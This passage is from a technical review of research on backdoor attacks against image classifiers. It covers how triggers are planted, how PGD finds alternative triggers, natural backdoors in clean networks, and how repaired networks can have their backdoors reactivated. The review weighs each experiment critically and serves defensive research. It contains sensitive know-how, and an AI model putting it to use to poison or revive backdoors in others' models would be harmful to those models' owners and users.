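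For BadNets, the two groups were nearly the same halfway through the network, at 0.03 and 0.04, and differed only towards the end, reaching 0.27 and 0.02 in the last layer. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of this late similarity to the shared prediction, which also weakens the evidence from Mu and colleagues' feature distances. They suggest that PGD can exploit subtle triggers but not a visible patch, because its budget allows only subtle changes.

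That is plausible, but the test can't establish it for patches. The same paper shows that in transformers, information about a patch trigger reaches the class token only in the late layers. Halfway through the network, there is hardly any backdoor direction for a perturbation to follow, and by the time one appears, the prediction is forming too. We would therefore see low similarity for BadNets whether or not PGD used the backdoor.

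The CIFAR-10 results are also less clear than the share of images reaching the target class suggests. With WaNet at 10% poisoning, 38% of images reached that class, but their average similarity to the backdoor never exceeded about 0.26 at any layer. Similarity varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in the middle layers, so some perturbations followed the backdoor closely while others moved against it. With only ten classes, more images can reach the target class without the backdoor, which lowers the average. On CIFAR-100, hardly any images reach the target class by chance, so the backdoor can account for a larger share of the few that reach it.

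### Starting from triggered images

Karayalçin and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse. They started from triggered images, which the network already assigned to the target class, and used 15 steps of PGD to change the prediction. On CIFAR-100, roughly 20 to 50% of the images returned to their original class, compared with about 1% if the new predictions had been spread evenly across the classes. On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, the share was 60 to 71% for BadNets, blended triggers, SSBA and WaNet, based on the counts in the appendix.

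So the network still has information about what the image shows while the trigger is overriding it. When PGD weakens the trigger's effect, the true class is often the next most likely. The cosine similarities fit this account, because in the later layers they were strongly negative, often below −0.5, which means the perturbations were moving features back against the trigger's shift. This was true even of many images that ended up in a third class.

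For TrojanNN on CIFAR-100 at 10% poisoning, Karayalçin and colleagues report that 47.6% of images returned to their original class, but the appendix lists only 156 of 3,200, or 4.9%. The two figures agree if the 47.6% excludes images that never left the target class. In that case, PGD failed to move about 90% of the triggered images out of the target class. This fits the earlier finding that noise rarely changes a network's prediction once the trigger is present, and extends it to perturbations chosen to change the prediction.

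### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Abad and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 to attack CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks poisoned with patch, blended, WaNet or Input-Aware triggers. The backdoor's target was always class 0. They found that the target class was among those the attacked images reached least often. In the WaNet network, its share was 1.03%, about a tenth of what an even split across classes would give.

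They explain this by arguing that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary, and for most images another class is closer than the backdoor region. Attacks aimed at the target class usually succeed within the same budget in three of the four networks, so the region can still be reached.

The mathematics of PGD supports this explanation up to a point. Write zⱼ for the network's score for class j, pⱼ for the probability it assigns to that class, and y for the true class. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that PGD follows is

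∇L = Σ over j ≠ y of pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ∇z_y).

Each wrong class influences the attack in proportion to the probability the network already gives it. If the network gives a cat image a small probability of "dog" and a much smaller one of "airplane", the first steps mostly raise the score for "dog". This increases the influence of "dog", so later steps usually keep raising its score. A backdoor can change the outcome only if some small change to the image raises the target class's score steeply enough to overtake the classes the image already resembles.

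This is also a reason the number of classes would matter. A dataset with a hundred classes is more likely to contain one that closely resembles a given image's own class, such as another kind of tree for a picture of an oak. The image starts closer to that class than to the attacker's, so a perturbation will reach the attacker's class first only if the backdoor is very steep, as BPP's perhaps is.

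### What could account for the conflict

Neither the number of classes nor the kind of trigger can explain why Abad and colleagues disagree with Mu and colleagues, since both groups used CIFAR-10 and tested WaNet. Architecture also seems unlikely to explain it, because one group used an ordinary ResNet-18 and the other used a version that applies some operations in a different order. The transformers differ much more from both, yet their WaNet result was close to that of Mu and colleagues.

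The number of PGD steps seems unlikely to explain the disagreement either. More steps give an attack more time to find a steep route away from the nearest boundary, so 20 steps should reveal a pull towards the attacker's class at least as well as five. But Karayalçin and colleagues found a pull with five steps, while Abad and colleagues found none with 20. Mu and colleagues tuned their perturbations separately, which could have made a difference, but the transformers showed a similar pull at 8/255, the same budget that Abad and colleagues used.

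Weak backdoors may explain some of the cases without a pull, but not all of them. WaNet worked on 99.5% of triggered images for Mu and colleagues but only 60.3% for Abad and colleagues, and a half-learned trigger may not create a steep enough route to the target class. The transformer results partly support this, since WaNet's share on CIFAR-10 was only 11.4% at the lowest poisoning rate. But Abad and colleagues also found no pull with the BadNets trigger, which worked 97.3% of the time. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, the transformers with blended and TrojanNN backdoors had success rates above 99% and showed no pull. Those with BadNets and WaNet had success rates below 80% and sent more images to the target class.

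The remaining explanation is that the teams trained their networks differently, which is the most likely one but vague. Abad and colleagues took networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and retrained them for at most 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Their poisoned networks were only 79% accurate on clean images, compared with about 94% for those of Mu and colleagues. A less accurate network probably has more images close to an ordinary boundary, which PGD would cross before it reached the backdoor.

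Starting from ImageNet weights can't be the whole reason, because Mu and colleagues did the same for Tiny-ImageNet and list it among the datasets where they saw the pull. Low accuracy doesn't consistently go with a weak pull either. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, the WaNet and BPP transformers were about 71 to 72% accurate on clean images, compared with about 82 to 83% for the other four in the table, yet BPP had by far the strongest pull. The accuracy gap also suggests that BackdoorBench's networks differ in more than their triggers, so some of the apparent effect of subtle triggers may come from the training procedures used with them.

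None of these differences explains why the target class receives only 1% of the attacked images. If the backdoor were too weak or too distant to attract them, class 0 should receive roughly as many as it would in a clean network. Either the network would have assigned few attacked images to class 0 even without poisoning, or poisoning pushed the class's boundary away from clean images. Abad and colleagues measured the clean network's accuracy and its response to the trigger, but to tell these two possibilities apart, they would need to run the same untargeted attack on it and count the images it assigns to class 0.

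## Are alternative triggers using the backdoor, or are they ordinary adversarial examples?

An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image can usually make a poisoned classifier predict the target class, but it can usually do the same to a clean classifier, so its success is weak evidence that it uses the backdoor. A fixed pattern that works on many images is better evidence, although clean classifiers also have many weaknesses of this kind. The difference poisoning makes is mainly that smaller patterns work, or kinds of pattern that clean classifiers resist.

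A clean classifier can serve as the control only if the search uses the same budget and target class on both the clean and poisoned classifiers, because some classes are easier to reach than others even without poisoning. Sun and colleagues ran their search on clean classifiers, where it mostly failed, but the search was hand-made and may have failed because it was poorly designed.

### An attack that follows the backdoor direction

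Abad and colleagues tried to answer this question with a feature-guided attack. It favors perturbations that reach the target class by using the backdoor over those that imitate real members of the class.

Write φ(x) for the network's internal features, which for ResNet-18 are the 512 numbers it computes just before its final layer, and T(x) for the image with the trigger. The backdoor direction d is again the average shift in features that the trigger causes, here scaled to length 1:

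d = (mean φ(T(x)) − mean φ(x)) / ‖mean φ(T(x)) − mean φ(x)‖.

For each image, the attack looks for a change δ within the budget that minimises

L(t, f(x + δ)) − β · A(δ),

where L is the loss for the target class t, A measures how closely the shift in features follows d, and β sets the importance of following it. With β = 0, this is ordinary targeted PGD.

Computing d requires the original trigger, so the outsider Sun and colleagues had in mind could not use this attack. Someone who already has the trigger has little need for a substitute unless the owner has disabled the original. The perturbations are also specific to each image, whereas Sun and colleagues' patches worked on most images without further computation. Abad and colleagues still call their perturbations alternative triggers, and leave the search for a universal one to future work.

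To check that d captures the backdoor, they took 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, and moved each image's features gradually along d. The features at each stage were

φ(x) + α · s · d,

where s is the distance between the image's clean and triggered features and α runs from 0 to 1.5. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at α = 0, about 90% at α = 0.6 and close to 100% at α = 1.

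Almost any network would pass this test. The final layer of a ResNet-18 is linear, so each class's score changes linearly with α, and converting these scores to probabilities normally gives a smooth S-shaped curve. At α = 1, the features have moved about as far as the trigger would move them, and the network already assigns triggered images to the target class. Moving from the average features of cats to the average features of airplanes in a clean network should produce a similar curve.

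### Guidance does not make the attack stronger

Abad and colleagues report the following success rates on poisoned ResNet-18 networks.

| Dataset | Attack and budget | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted PGD, 8/255 | 98.18% | 96.99% | 99.07% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted PGD, 32/255 | 99.89% | 99.67% | 100.0% | 93.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature-guided, 32/255 | 99.78% | 99.53% | 100.0% | 92.36% |
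| CIFAR-100 | Targeted PGD, 8/255 | 75.19% | 72.90% | 83.05% | 7.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | Targeted PGD, 32/255 | 98.37% | 95.48% | 99.17% | 82.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature-guided, 32/255 | 96.32% | 94.19% | 98.66% | 79.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Targeted PGD, 8/255 | 34.49% | 91.50% | 50.56% | 10.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Targeted PGD, 32/255 | 93.20% | 98.08% | 96.36% | 68.80% |
| Feature-guided, same dataset | 32/255 | 89.48% | 97.52% | 96.30% | 63.44% |

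At 32/255, plain targeted PGD does better than the guided attack in eleven of the twelve comparisons and ties in the other, although it takes 20 steps and the guided attack takes 200. This is unsurprising because the guided attack has to satisfy a second aim. Abad and colleagues instead emphasise that, on the CIFAR-10 WaNet network, untargeted PGD sends 1.03% of images to the target class and the guided attack sends 100%. But targeted PGD also reaches 100%, so the gap comes from giving the attack a target class.

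The guided perturbations do follow d more closely than those from targeted PGD. Abad and colleagues nevertheless describe the two attacks as similar in both alignment and success, and infer that the backdoor region is large enough for different searches to end up in it. There is a simpler explanation. Write wⱼ for the final layer's weights for class j and zⱼ for that class's score. To change the answer from the true class y to t, a perturbation must shift the features by some Δ with

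(wₜ − w_y) · Δ > z_y − zₜ.

The trigger must satisfy the same condition, so d probably points largely along these weight differences. Any successful perturbation then tends to align with d, whether or not it uses the backdoor. Mu and colleagues' feature comparison had the same weakness, because they also measured just before the final layer.

Input-Aware is the clear exception to the high success rates. Abad and colleagues attribute this to its triggers differing from image to image, but WaNet's do too, and the WaNet networks are among the easiest to attack. The guided attack's reliance on an average direction can't explain it either, because targeted PGD doesn't use that direction and also does poorly. Input-Aware trains the network alongside a generator that keeps producing new triggers, which may make the target class harder to reach with small perturbations.

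### The missing clean control

Abad and colleagues report no results for targeted PGD on clean networks, so the 98.18% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 has no baseline. Targeted attacks at 8/255 normally succeed on most images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A clean network's result could therefore be nearly as high.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a similar comparison that does include clean networks. They used PGD to find a single perturbation, added to every image that already carried the trigger, that sent as many of the images as possible to the target class. The perturbation was limited to 0.05 in L∞, or about 13/255. They attacked clean networks and repaired poisoned networks, and averaged the results over several kinds of backdoor and repair method.

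| Network and dataset | Clean | Poisoned, then repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% |

The 85% comes from a single shared perturbation, which is harder to find than a separate one for each image. The best perturbation for an individual image must do at least as well as the shared one, so a strong enough per-image attack on that clean network would succeed on at least 85% of the same images. Abad and colleagues' targeted PGD reaches 99.73% on the BadNets network with a slightly larger budget of 16/255. If the two clean networks are comparable, poisoning explains at most about 15 points of that success rate, and probably much less.

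On Tiny ImageNet, the repaired networks are 31 points more vulnerable than the clean ones, which suggests that traces of the backdoor help the attack. We can't infer from this how much easier an intact poisoned network is to attack from ordinary images, because Zhu and colleagues start from triggered images and the repair itself may have changed the networks' robustness. The comparison also suggests that datasets with many classes are better for testing whether attacks use the backdoor, because clean networks resist the attack more often on those datasets.

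Abad and colleagues' own Tiny ImageNet results contain a hint of the same effect. In networks with the same architecture, targeted PGD at 8/255 succeeds on 91.50% of images with the blended backdoor and 34.49% with BadNets. Weaknesses that come from the photographs should affect both about equally, so the blended backdoor has probably given the attack an additional way to reach the target class. A small perturbation can partly imitate a faint pattern spread across an image, but it can't reproduce the white square used by BadNets. VGG-19 networks show a similar gap under the guided attack, 96% against 40%, although they had undergone some retraining. On CIFAR-100, however, the blended network is no easier to attack than the BadNets one.

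### A picture rather than a proof

Abad and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training, but the definitions, assumption and geometric interpretation in the body of the paper do not add up to a proof.

In their picture, the features of images outside the target class form a cloud that is thin in direction d. The trigger moves the cloud along d into the target region. The network compresses images into far fewer numbers, so many different changes to an image can produce the same movement.

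A small change δ to an image shifts the classifier's features by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so J has 512 rows and 3,072 columns. At least 2,560 independent changes n therefore satisfy Jn = 0, which means they do not shift the features under this approximation. If δ moves the features along d, so does δ + n for every such n. There are therefore many alternatives to δ, as long as they stay small enough for the approximation to hold.

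But this argument does not depend on poisoning. A clean network compresses images in the same way, so there are also many ways to move its features from "cat" to "airplane". To prove that backdoor training creates the weakness, one would have to find a perturbation that works on the poisoned network and show that no perturbation of the same size works on the clean one.

### Removing the direction from the network

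Shifting last-layer features along a direction and seeing how the answer changes is a weak test. Karayalçin and colleagues ran a better test on vision transformers by intervening in earlier layers and editing the direction out of the weights. Their method also requires the trigger, and they don't present it as a practical defence.

They used 33 poisoned transformers whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time. Adding the backdoor direction to the features of clean images at one layer sent 93.7% of the images to the target class on average, when they changed all the tokens, meaning the features of every image patch as well as the class token. Changing only the class token had this effect on 67.6%. They then removed the direction from every weight matrix W that writes to the transformer's running features,

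W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

where r̂ is the direction at the layer that represented the trigger best. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Blended triggers on CIFAR-100 were the one failure.

The small loss of accuracy suggests that the backdoor uses a direction the network hardly needs for anything else. This evidence is weaker on datasets with many classes, where an edit that stopped the network from ever predicting the target class would also disable the trigger and barely lower accuracy. Losing one class in a hundred would lower CIFAR-100 accuracy by roughly 0.8 points, and the observed drop was 0.6. On Tiny ImageNet, losing a class would lower accuracy by about 0.35 points, and the observed drop was 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it would lower accuracy by about 9.5 points, but the observed drop was only 1.5, so the edited networks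 must still recognise most images of the target class.

This kind of edit could also test whether alternative triggers use the backdoor. Removing the direction should make them succeed much less often if they do, but should make little difference if they are ordinary adversarial examples.

### Natural backdoors

Patches and other reusable patterns seem a more promising place to find damage from poisoning, since a clean network has no obvious reason to respond to them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural backdoors in models downloaded from public sources and found them everywhere. A revised version of the study, Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, published in 2024, counts 315 natural backdoors in 54 clean models, with at least one in every model. There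 were 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 text classifiers. (The 2022 abstract gives the same 315 backdoors but 56 models.)

They used 20 kinds of planted backdoor to guide their search for natural triggers. For patches, the search optimises a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, with a penalty that rises steeply as the trigger approaches a size limit. For triggers that change an image's style, it converts the image into features, alters them and converts them back. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than a planted one of the same kind. The search for patches used 300 images for ImageNet networks and 100 for CIFAR-10 networks.

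A small patch can make a clean ImageNet classifier assign most images to one class. On a standard VGG16 network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, did this to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It had roughly half the area of Sun and colleagues' 30-by-30-pixel patches. When Tao and colleagues ran Sun and colleagues' smoothing method on a clean ImageNet network, the resulting patches worked only about 2% of the time. The low error rates that Sun and colleagues measured on clean networks therefore seem to be due largely to their search method, although their networks had at most ten classes and VGG16 distinguishes 1,000.

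Tao and colleagues compare this patch with a planted trigger that covers 4.6% of the image, and conclude from this that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit. But the attacker chose that size, and a smaller patch might also have worked on the poisoned network. In two of the networks that Wang and colleagues studied, the reconstructed patch was less than a sixth the size of the original trigger.

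Average success rates on the 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks varied widely by trigger type. The last column repeats the rates Wei and colleagues measured for planted triggers on poisoned networks.

| Kind of trigger | Natural trigger on clean networks | Planted trigger on a poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 95.03% |
| Blended | 86.39% | 99.92% |
| Input-dependent (Input-Aware) | 57.73% | 98.26% |
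| Warping (WaNet) | 31.50% | 89.73% |

The natural rates are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest the search found for a network after trying five or six target classes. They also include the target class's own images, so a useless trigger would score about 10%. Even so, the patch results leave little room for poisoning to make a difference at this size. Composite triggers had the highest natural rate, 99.95%, but they replace half the picture with part of another one, so the target label can be partly correct, as when that half shows an airplane and the network answers "airplane".

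Natural backdoors also exist in text. Adding the single word "tomatoes" to film reviews made a clean classifier misjudge about 90% of them.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They trained three networks on different random selections of 80% of CIFAR-10 and searched each for a patch trigger between the same two classes. The triggers were all mostly blue pixels, and they worked on 81 to 96% of images when transferred between the networks. This suggests testing a trigger on a clean network trained on the same photographs, where it should work if it exploits patterns in the photographs and fail if it depends on the planted backdoor. The clean network needs a similar architecture, since triggers from a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer.

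### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. They support this with examples instead of a theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In another, they left the training data unchanged, but adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish still made the network predict "tennis ball". Adding deer antlers to an image has a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks.

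Cat owners might really have photographed their cats in hats, so a clean dataset could be identical to the poisoned one. Training on either would produce the same classifier. Inspecting the data or the classifier then couldn't reveal whether anyone had tampered with the data, because the two datasets would differ only in how the photographs came to exist.

That rules out a universal test for backdoors, but it leaves a narrower question open. Given a set of suspect images, one can still ask what the classifier would have learned without them. Khaddaj and colleagues' definition of a feature's strength works this way. For a feature such as "contains a red square", let g(k) be the average output on images with that feature after training on exactly k other examples of it. The output here is the score of the image's label minus the highest score of any other class. The strength is the effect of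 one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They then assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally many examples. They reason that g must rise quickly at some point, because it starts low, when the trigger has no effect before poisoning, and ends high, when the attack works. But g need not be rising at the number of examples where it is measured. In one set-up with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, they trained networks on random halves of the data, each with around 1,235 poisoned images. Adding one more poisoned image made no difference, and the estimated strengths separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.61. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, so that each network saw fewer poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

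Khaddaj and colleagues used the assumption to build a filter for training data. They estimated each image's influence on the others by training 100,000 small networks for each of eight set-ups, then removed the most suspicious images, usually 10% of the total. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 4% in every set-up. The filter would remove the same share of an untampered dataset, so its removals don't show whether a dataset was poisoned. It could also rank images with a strong enough natural feature, such as the hats, as the most suspicious.

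### Differences that remain

Natural and planted backdoors can look alike, but they differ in several experiments. Size is the best documented difference. Qiao and colleagues found that 3-by-3 patches almost never sent images to a class that the attacker hadn't targeted, with average success below 5.8%. Natural patches reached 88% on clean CIFAR-10 networks, but they could be much larger. The planted patch in Tao and colleagues' illustration covers 6% of the image, which would be about 60 pixels on CIFAR-10. So a patch of roughly 60 pixels can often control a clean network, while a nine-pixel patch usually needs a planted backdoor to work.

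The difference in size is less reliable on other datasets. *Universal Soldier* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors with universal perturbations, explains that a search for a trigger can exploit either the planted pattern or a distinctive feature of the class. The planted pattern is stronger on small, simple datasets, but on GTSRB and larger datasets, some classes have features strong enough to give equally small triggers without poisoning. Neural Cleanse found nothing suspicious in the clean networks that Wang and colleagues tested, but it found 24 of the natural backdoors in Tao and colleagues' collection.

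Warping is a clearer case. On every clean CIFAR-10 network, the best warps that Tao and colleagues found worked on fewer than half the images, and the average was 31.5%. They suggest that such distortions of fine lines don't occur in real photographs, so clean networks don't learn to associate them with a class. This fits Manoj and Blum's account, in which backdoors use parts of the input space where ordinary images don't occur. A universal warp that worked on 90% of images would therefore be good evidence of poisoning, if it was no stronger than the warps in this search.

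Planted and natural backdoors also seem to work differently inside the network. Fine-pruning, a repair method that removes neurons with little activity on clean images, hardly affected natural patch triggers. Tao and colleagues report a similar result for Wu and Wang's pruning method, which is very effective against planted backdoors. This is probably because a planted backdoor relies on neurons that do little else, while a natural one relies on neurons that are also needed to recognise ordinary images.

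Natural triggers may also control the network's answer less reliably than planted ones. STRIP detects triggered inputs by mixing each input with many clean images and checking whether the network keeps giving the same answer. It relies on planted triggers still working after the mixing. When Tao and colleagues tried it on natural patch triggers that worked on images of any class, it missed at least a fifth of the triggered inputs in 16 of 20 ImageNet networks, apparently because features from the other images overpowered the trigger. Grosse and colleagues had found natural patterns about as stable as planted ones, but they tested stability by adding random noise, which doesn't introduce competing features.

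None of these differences implies that a planted backdoor harms images without a trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments suggest that it mostly doesn't. As the number of poisoned training images rose, the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring other class grew for triggered images but stayed flat for clean ones. However, an image's distance to the decision boundary depends on how steeply those scores change as well as on the gap between them. The plots also show only five clean images for each set-up and a narrow range of poisoning, such as 360 to 400 poisoned images, so they don't show the effect of the first few hundred.

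## Does neutralising the trigger repair the classifier?

Neutralising the trigger often leaves part of the backdoor in the network. Unlike clean networks, many repaired networks relearn the backdoor from a handful of poisoned images. The damage seems reversible, though, since an owner who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor thoroughly enough to prevent this relearning.

On the usual view, a backdoor is only a link between one pattern and one class, so removing that link should leave a network that behaves like a clean one. If poisoning did wider damage, some of it should remain once the trigger no longer works.

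Researchers usually judge a repair by clean accuracy and the trigger's success rate, but a repaired network can do well on both while the trigger still causes errors. Wei and colleagues also measured how often repaired networks classified triggered images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, fine-pruning cut the success rate of WaNet's warping trigger from 99.5% to 3.9%, and the network still classified 53.8% of ordinary images correctly. But it classified only 2.4% of the warped images correctly and assigned nearly all the others to classes that were neither right nor the attacker's, so the targeted backdoor had become an untargeted one. A network repaired with a method based on Neural Cleanse classified 51.6% of the warped images correctly, which shows that the warp hadn't made them unrecognisable.

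### Attacking networks after repair

Abad and colleagues repaired their poisoned networks in three ways, then ran their feature-guided attack, which follows the backdoor direction, on the repaired networks. In the simplest repair, an owner who has found the trigger fine-tunes the network for five epochs on data in which a tenth of the images carry the trigger but have their true labels.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the poisoned network until its attention maps resemble those of a clean teacher network. Attention maps show which parts of an image most strongly activate a network's intermediate layers. Abad and colleagues trained the teacher on the whole unpoisoned dataset. An owner who had such a teacher could use it in place of the poisoned network, so this test is generous to NAD.

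BAN disturbs the network's neurons in the way that most increases its errors, then fine-tunes the network to classify correctly despite the disturbance. It relies on Wu and Wang's finding that disturbing a poisoned network's neurons pushes its predictions towards the target class. The owner needs some clean images, here 5% of the training data, but does not need to know the trigger.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

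| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Feature-guided attack after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Feature-guided attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

These figures can't show that a backdoor survived unless we also have a clean network's result under the same attack. Zhu and colleagues fooled a clean CIFAR-10 network on 85% of images with a single shared perturbation, so this kind of attack can succeed without a backdoor.

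The interpretation also depends on the perturbation budget, which the paper leaves unclear, giving 32/255 for the main experiments and 8/255 as the default in an appendix. If the budget was 32/255, both repairs made every network harder to attack, since the attack had succeeded on 92 to 100% of images before repair. If it was 8/255, the results would suggest that repair itself weakened the Input-Aware network, since targeted PGD's success rate would have risen from 22% to 74% or 85%.

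It is also unclear what the attack follows in a repaired network. The backdoor direction is defined by a shift in features, and once the trigger has almost no effect on the prediction, that shift may be small and have little to do with the target class.

Abad and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored classifiers on correctly labelled triggered images. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance, except for Input-Aware, and mostly preserved clean accuracy. Feature-guided perturbations still often worked on the fine-tuned classifiers, whether they were made before or after fine-tuning.

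Abad and colleagues then tried the same repair on the alternative triggers. They made feature-guided perturbations at 8/255, fine-tuned the network on the perturbed images with their true labels, and attacked it again. On CIFAR-10, the new attack still succeeded on more than 95% of images against the BadNets, WaNet and blended networks. They conclude that suppressing one alternative trigger leaves the backdoor region open to others. However, each perturbation is fitted to one image, so the network has no common pattern to unlearn, and a clean network would probably also be easy to fool after such brief training. The Input-Aware ResNet-18 seems to be an exception, with a success rate of 10%, but it was hard to attack at this budget even before the repair.

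### How quickly the backdoor comes back

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran a test that does include clean networks. They reasoned that a network with traces of a backdoor should relearn it faster than one that never had it. After repairing a network, they retrained it for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They used less than 1% as many triggered images as the original poisoning had, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 network with a poisoning rate of 5%.

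Retraining quickly restored the backdoor after each of five repairs that don't require the original trigger. It raised the trigger's success rate by an average of about 82 percentage points after Wu and Wang's pruning method and about 85 points after FST, which resets the network's final layer before fine-tuning. In clean networks, the same retraining left the success rate low. A stricter control would have put the clean networks through each repair first, since a repair might make any network quicker to learn new patterns. Even so, this is the best evidence that a repair can disable the trigger without removing what the network learned from it.

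Relearning isn't much of a threat in itself, because anyone who can retrain the network could plant a new backdoor. It could still matter to an owner who fine-tunes a repaired network on new data that happens to contain a few of the attacker's images.

One kind of repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, did last. It is essentially the correct-label fine-tuning that Abad and colleagues tested. The table shows the trigger's average success rate on ResNet-18 networks with a poisoning rate of 5%. It also includes path-aware minimisation (PAM), a repair that Min and colleagues designed for owners who don't know the trigger.

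| Dataset | Before repair | Exact purification | Exact, then retraining | PAM | PAM, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.09% | 1.34% | 2.22% | 2.24% | 4.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.30% | 0.04% | 0.50% | 0.21% | 0.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.63% | 0.01% | 0.88% | 1.56% | 7.48% |

To see why some repairs last, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the poisoned network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

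(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and lowering t moves it back towards the poisoned one. With the ordinary repairs, the trigger's success rate passed 20% once the mixture was more than half poisoned. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until the mixture was more than 80% poisoned. The ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, at a point where the trigger can easily start working again.

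PAM tries to move the network further away. It first reconstructs an approximate trigger and gives the triggered images their true labels. At each training step, it computes the gradient at a point part of the way back to the poisoned network,

W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖,

where W is the current set of weights and ρ is the distance of the step back. It then applies that gradient to W. The network therefore has to learn weights that would still resist the trigger after a push towards the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on that dataset, which an owner who didn't know the attack could not do. They suggest choosing ρ by watching clean accuracy instead.

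PAM is more reliable for some triggers than for others. On Tiny ImageNet, retraining brought the success rate of SSBA's nearly invisible trigger back up to 14.3%, but the blended trigger's only to 0.4%.

Min and colleagues' results for exact purification can be reconciled with those of Abad and colleagues, who still found working perturbations after the same kind of repair, because the two tests measure different things. Retraining tests how much of the response to the trigger remains. The feature-guided attack searches for any small change that reaches the target class, and undefended networks nearly always allow one. A network with no backdoor left can therefore pass the retraining test and still be vulnerable to the attack.

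### Reviving the trigger without retraining

An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's network, so Min and colleagues also looked for changes to the image that would have the same effect. They trained a small generator network φ to produce a perturbation for each image, with a limit of 16/255. Its aim is to minimise

S( l_retrained(x), l_repaired(x + εφ(x)) ),

where l is a network's class scores, ε is the limit and S measures how much two sets of scores differ. The perturbed image should make the repaired network respond as the retrained one does to the original image.

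Because this also produced perturbations that fooled clean networks, Min and colleagues added a penalty for any perturbation that misled the network repaired by exact purification, which stood in for a clean one. On CIFAR-10, the resulting perturbations raised the success rate on triggered images by an average of 66 points across the five repairs. They had little effect on untriggered images or on clean networks. When Min and colleagues reused the perturbations on networks repaired by a different method, the average success rate was 32%.

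Min and colleagues infer that these are not ordinary adversarial perturbations, but their method partly produces that result by design. The penalty selects perturbations that fail on clean-looking networks. The generator also takes each image as input, so it could learn to add a harmful perturbation only when it detects the trigger, even if the classifier no longer responds to the trigger. The relearning test is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

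Zhu and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoor inside repaired networks. They picked out the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the poisoned network and measured how similarly those neurons behaved after repair. For each layer, let S be the similarity to the poisoned network on triggered images. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over the layers of

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_poisoned − S_clean),

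so that a clean network scores 0 and the poisoned one scores 1. Many repaired networks had high scores even though the trigger hardly worked. FST's were notably high, which agrees with how easily its networks relearned the backdoor.

However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor is dormant. A repaired network starts from the poisoned network's weights, while the clean one was trained separately, so the repaired network should resemble the poisoned one in many ways unrelated to the trigger. Computing the same score for neurons unrelated to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared origin. The scores still carry some information, because for most attacks, the backdoor was easier to reactivate in repaired networks with higher scores.

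The remaining traces may be of little use on simple datasets to an attacker who can only send images and read the scores. Zhu and colleagues allowed such an attacker up to 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on 59.9% of images in repaired networks and 57.0% in clean ones. The gap was much wider on Tiny ImageNet, with 40.8% in repaired networks and 14.0% in clean ones.

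### When the repair does the damage

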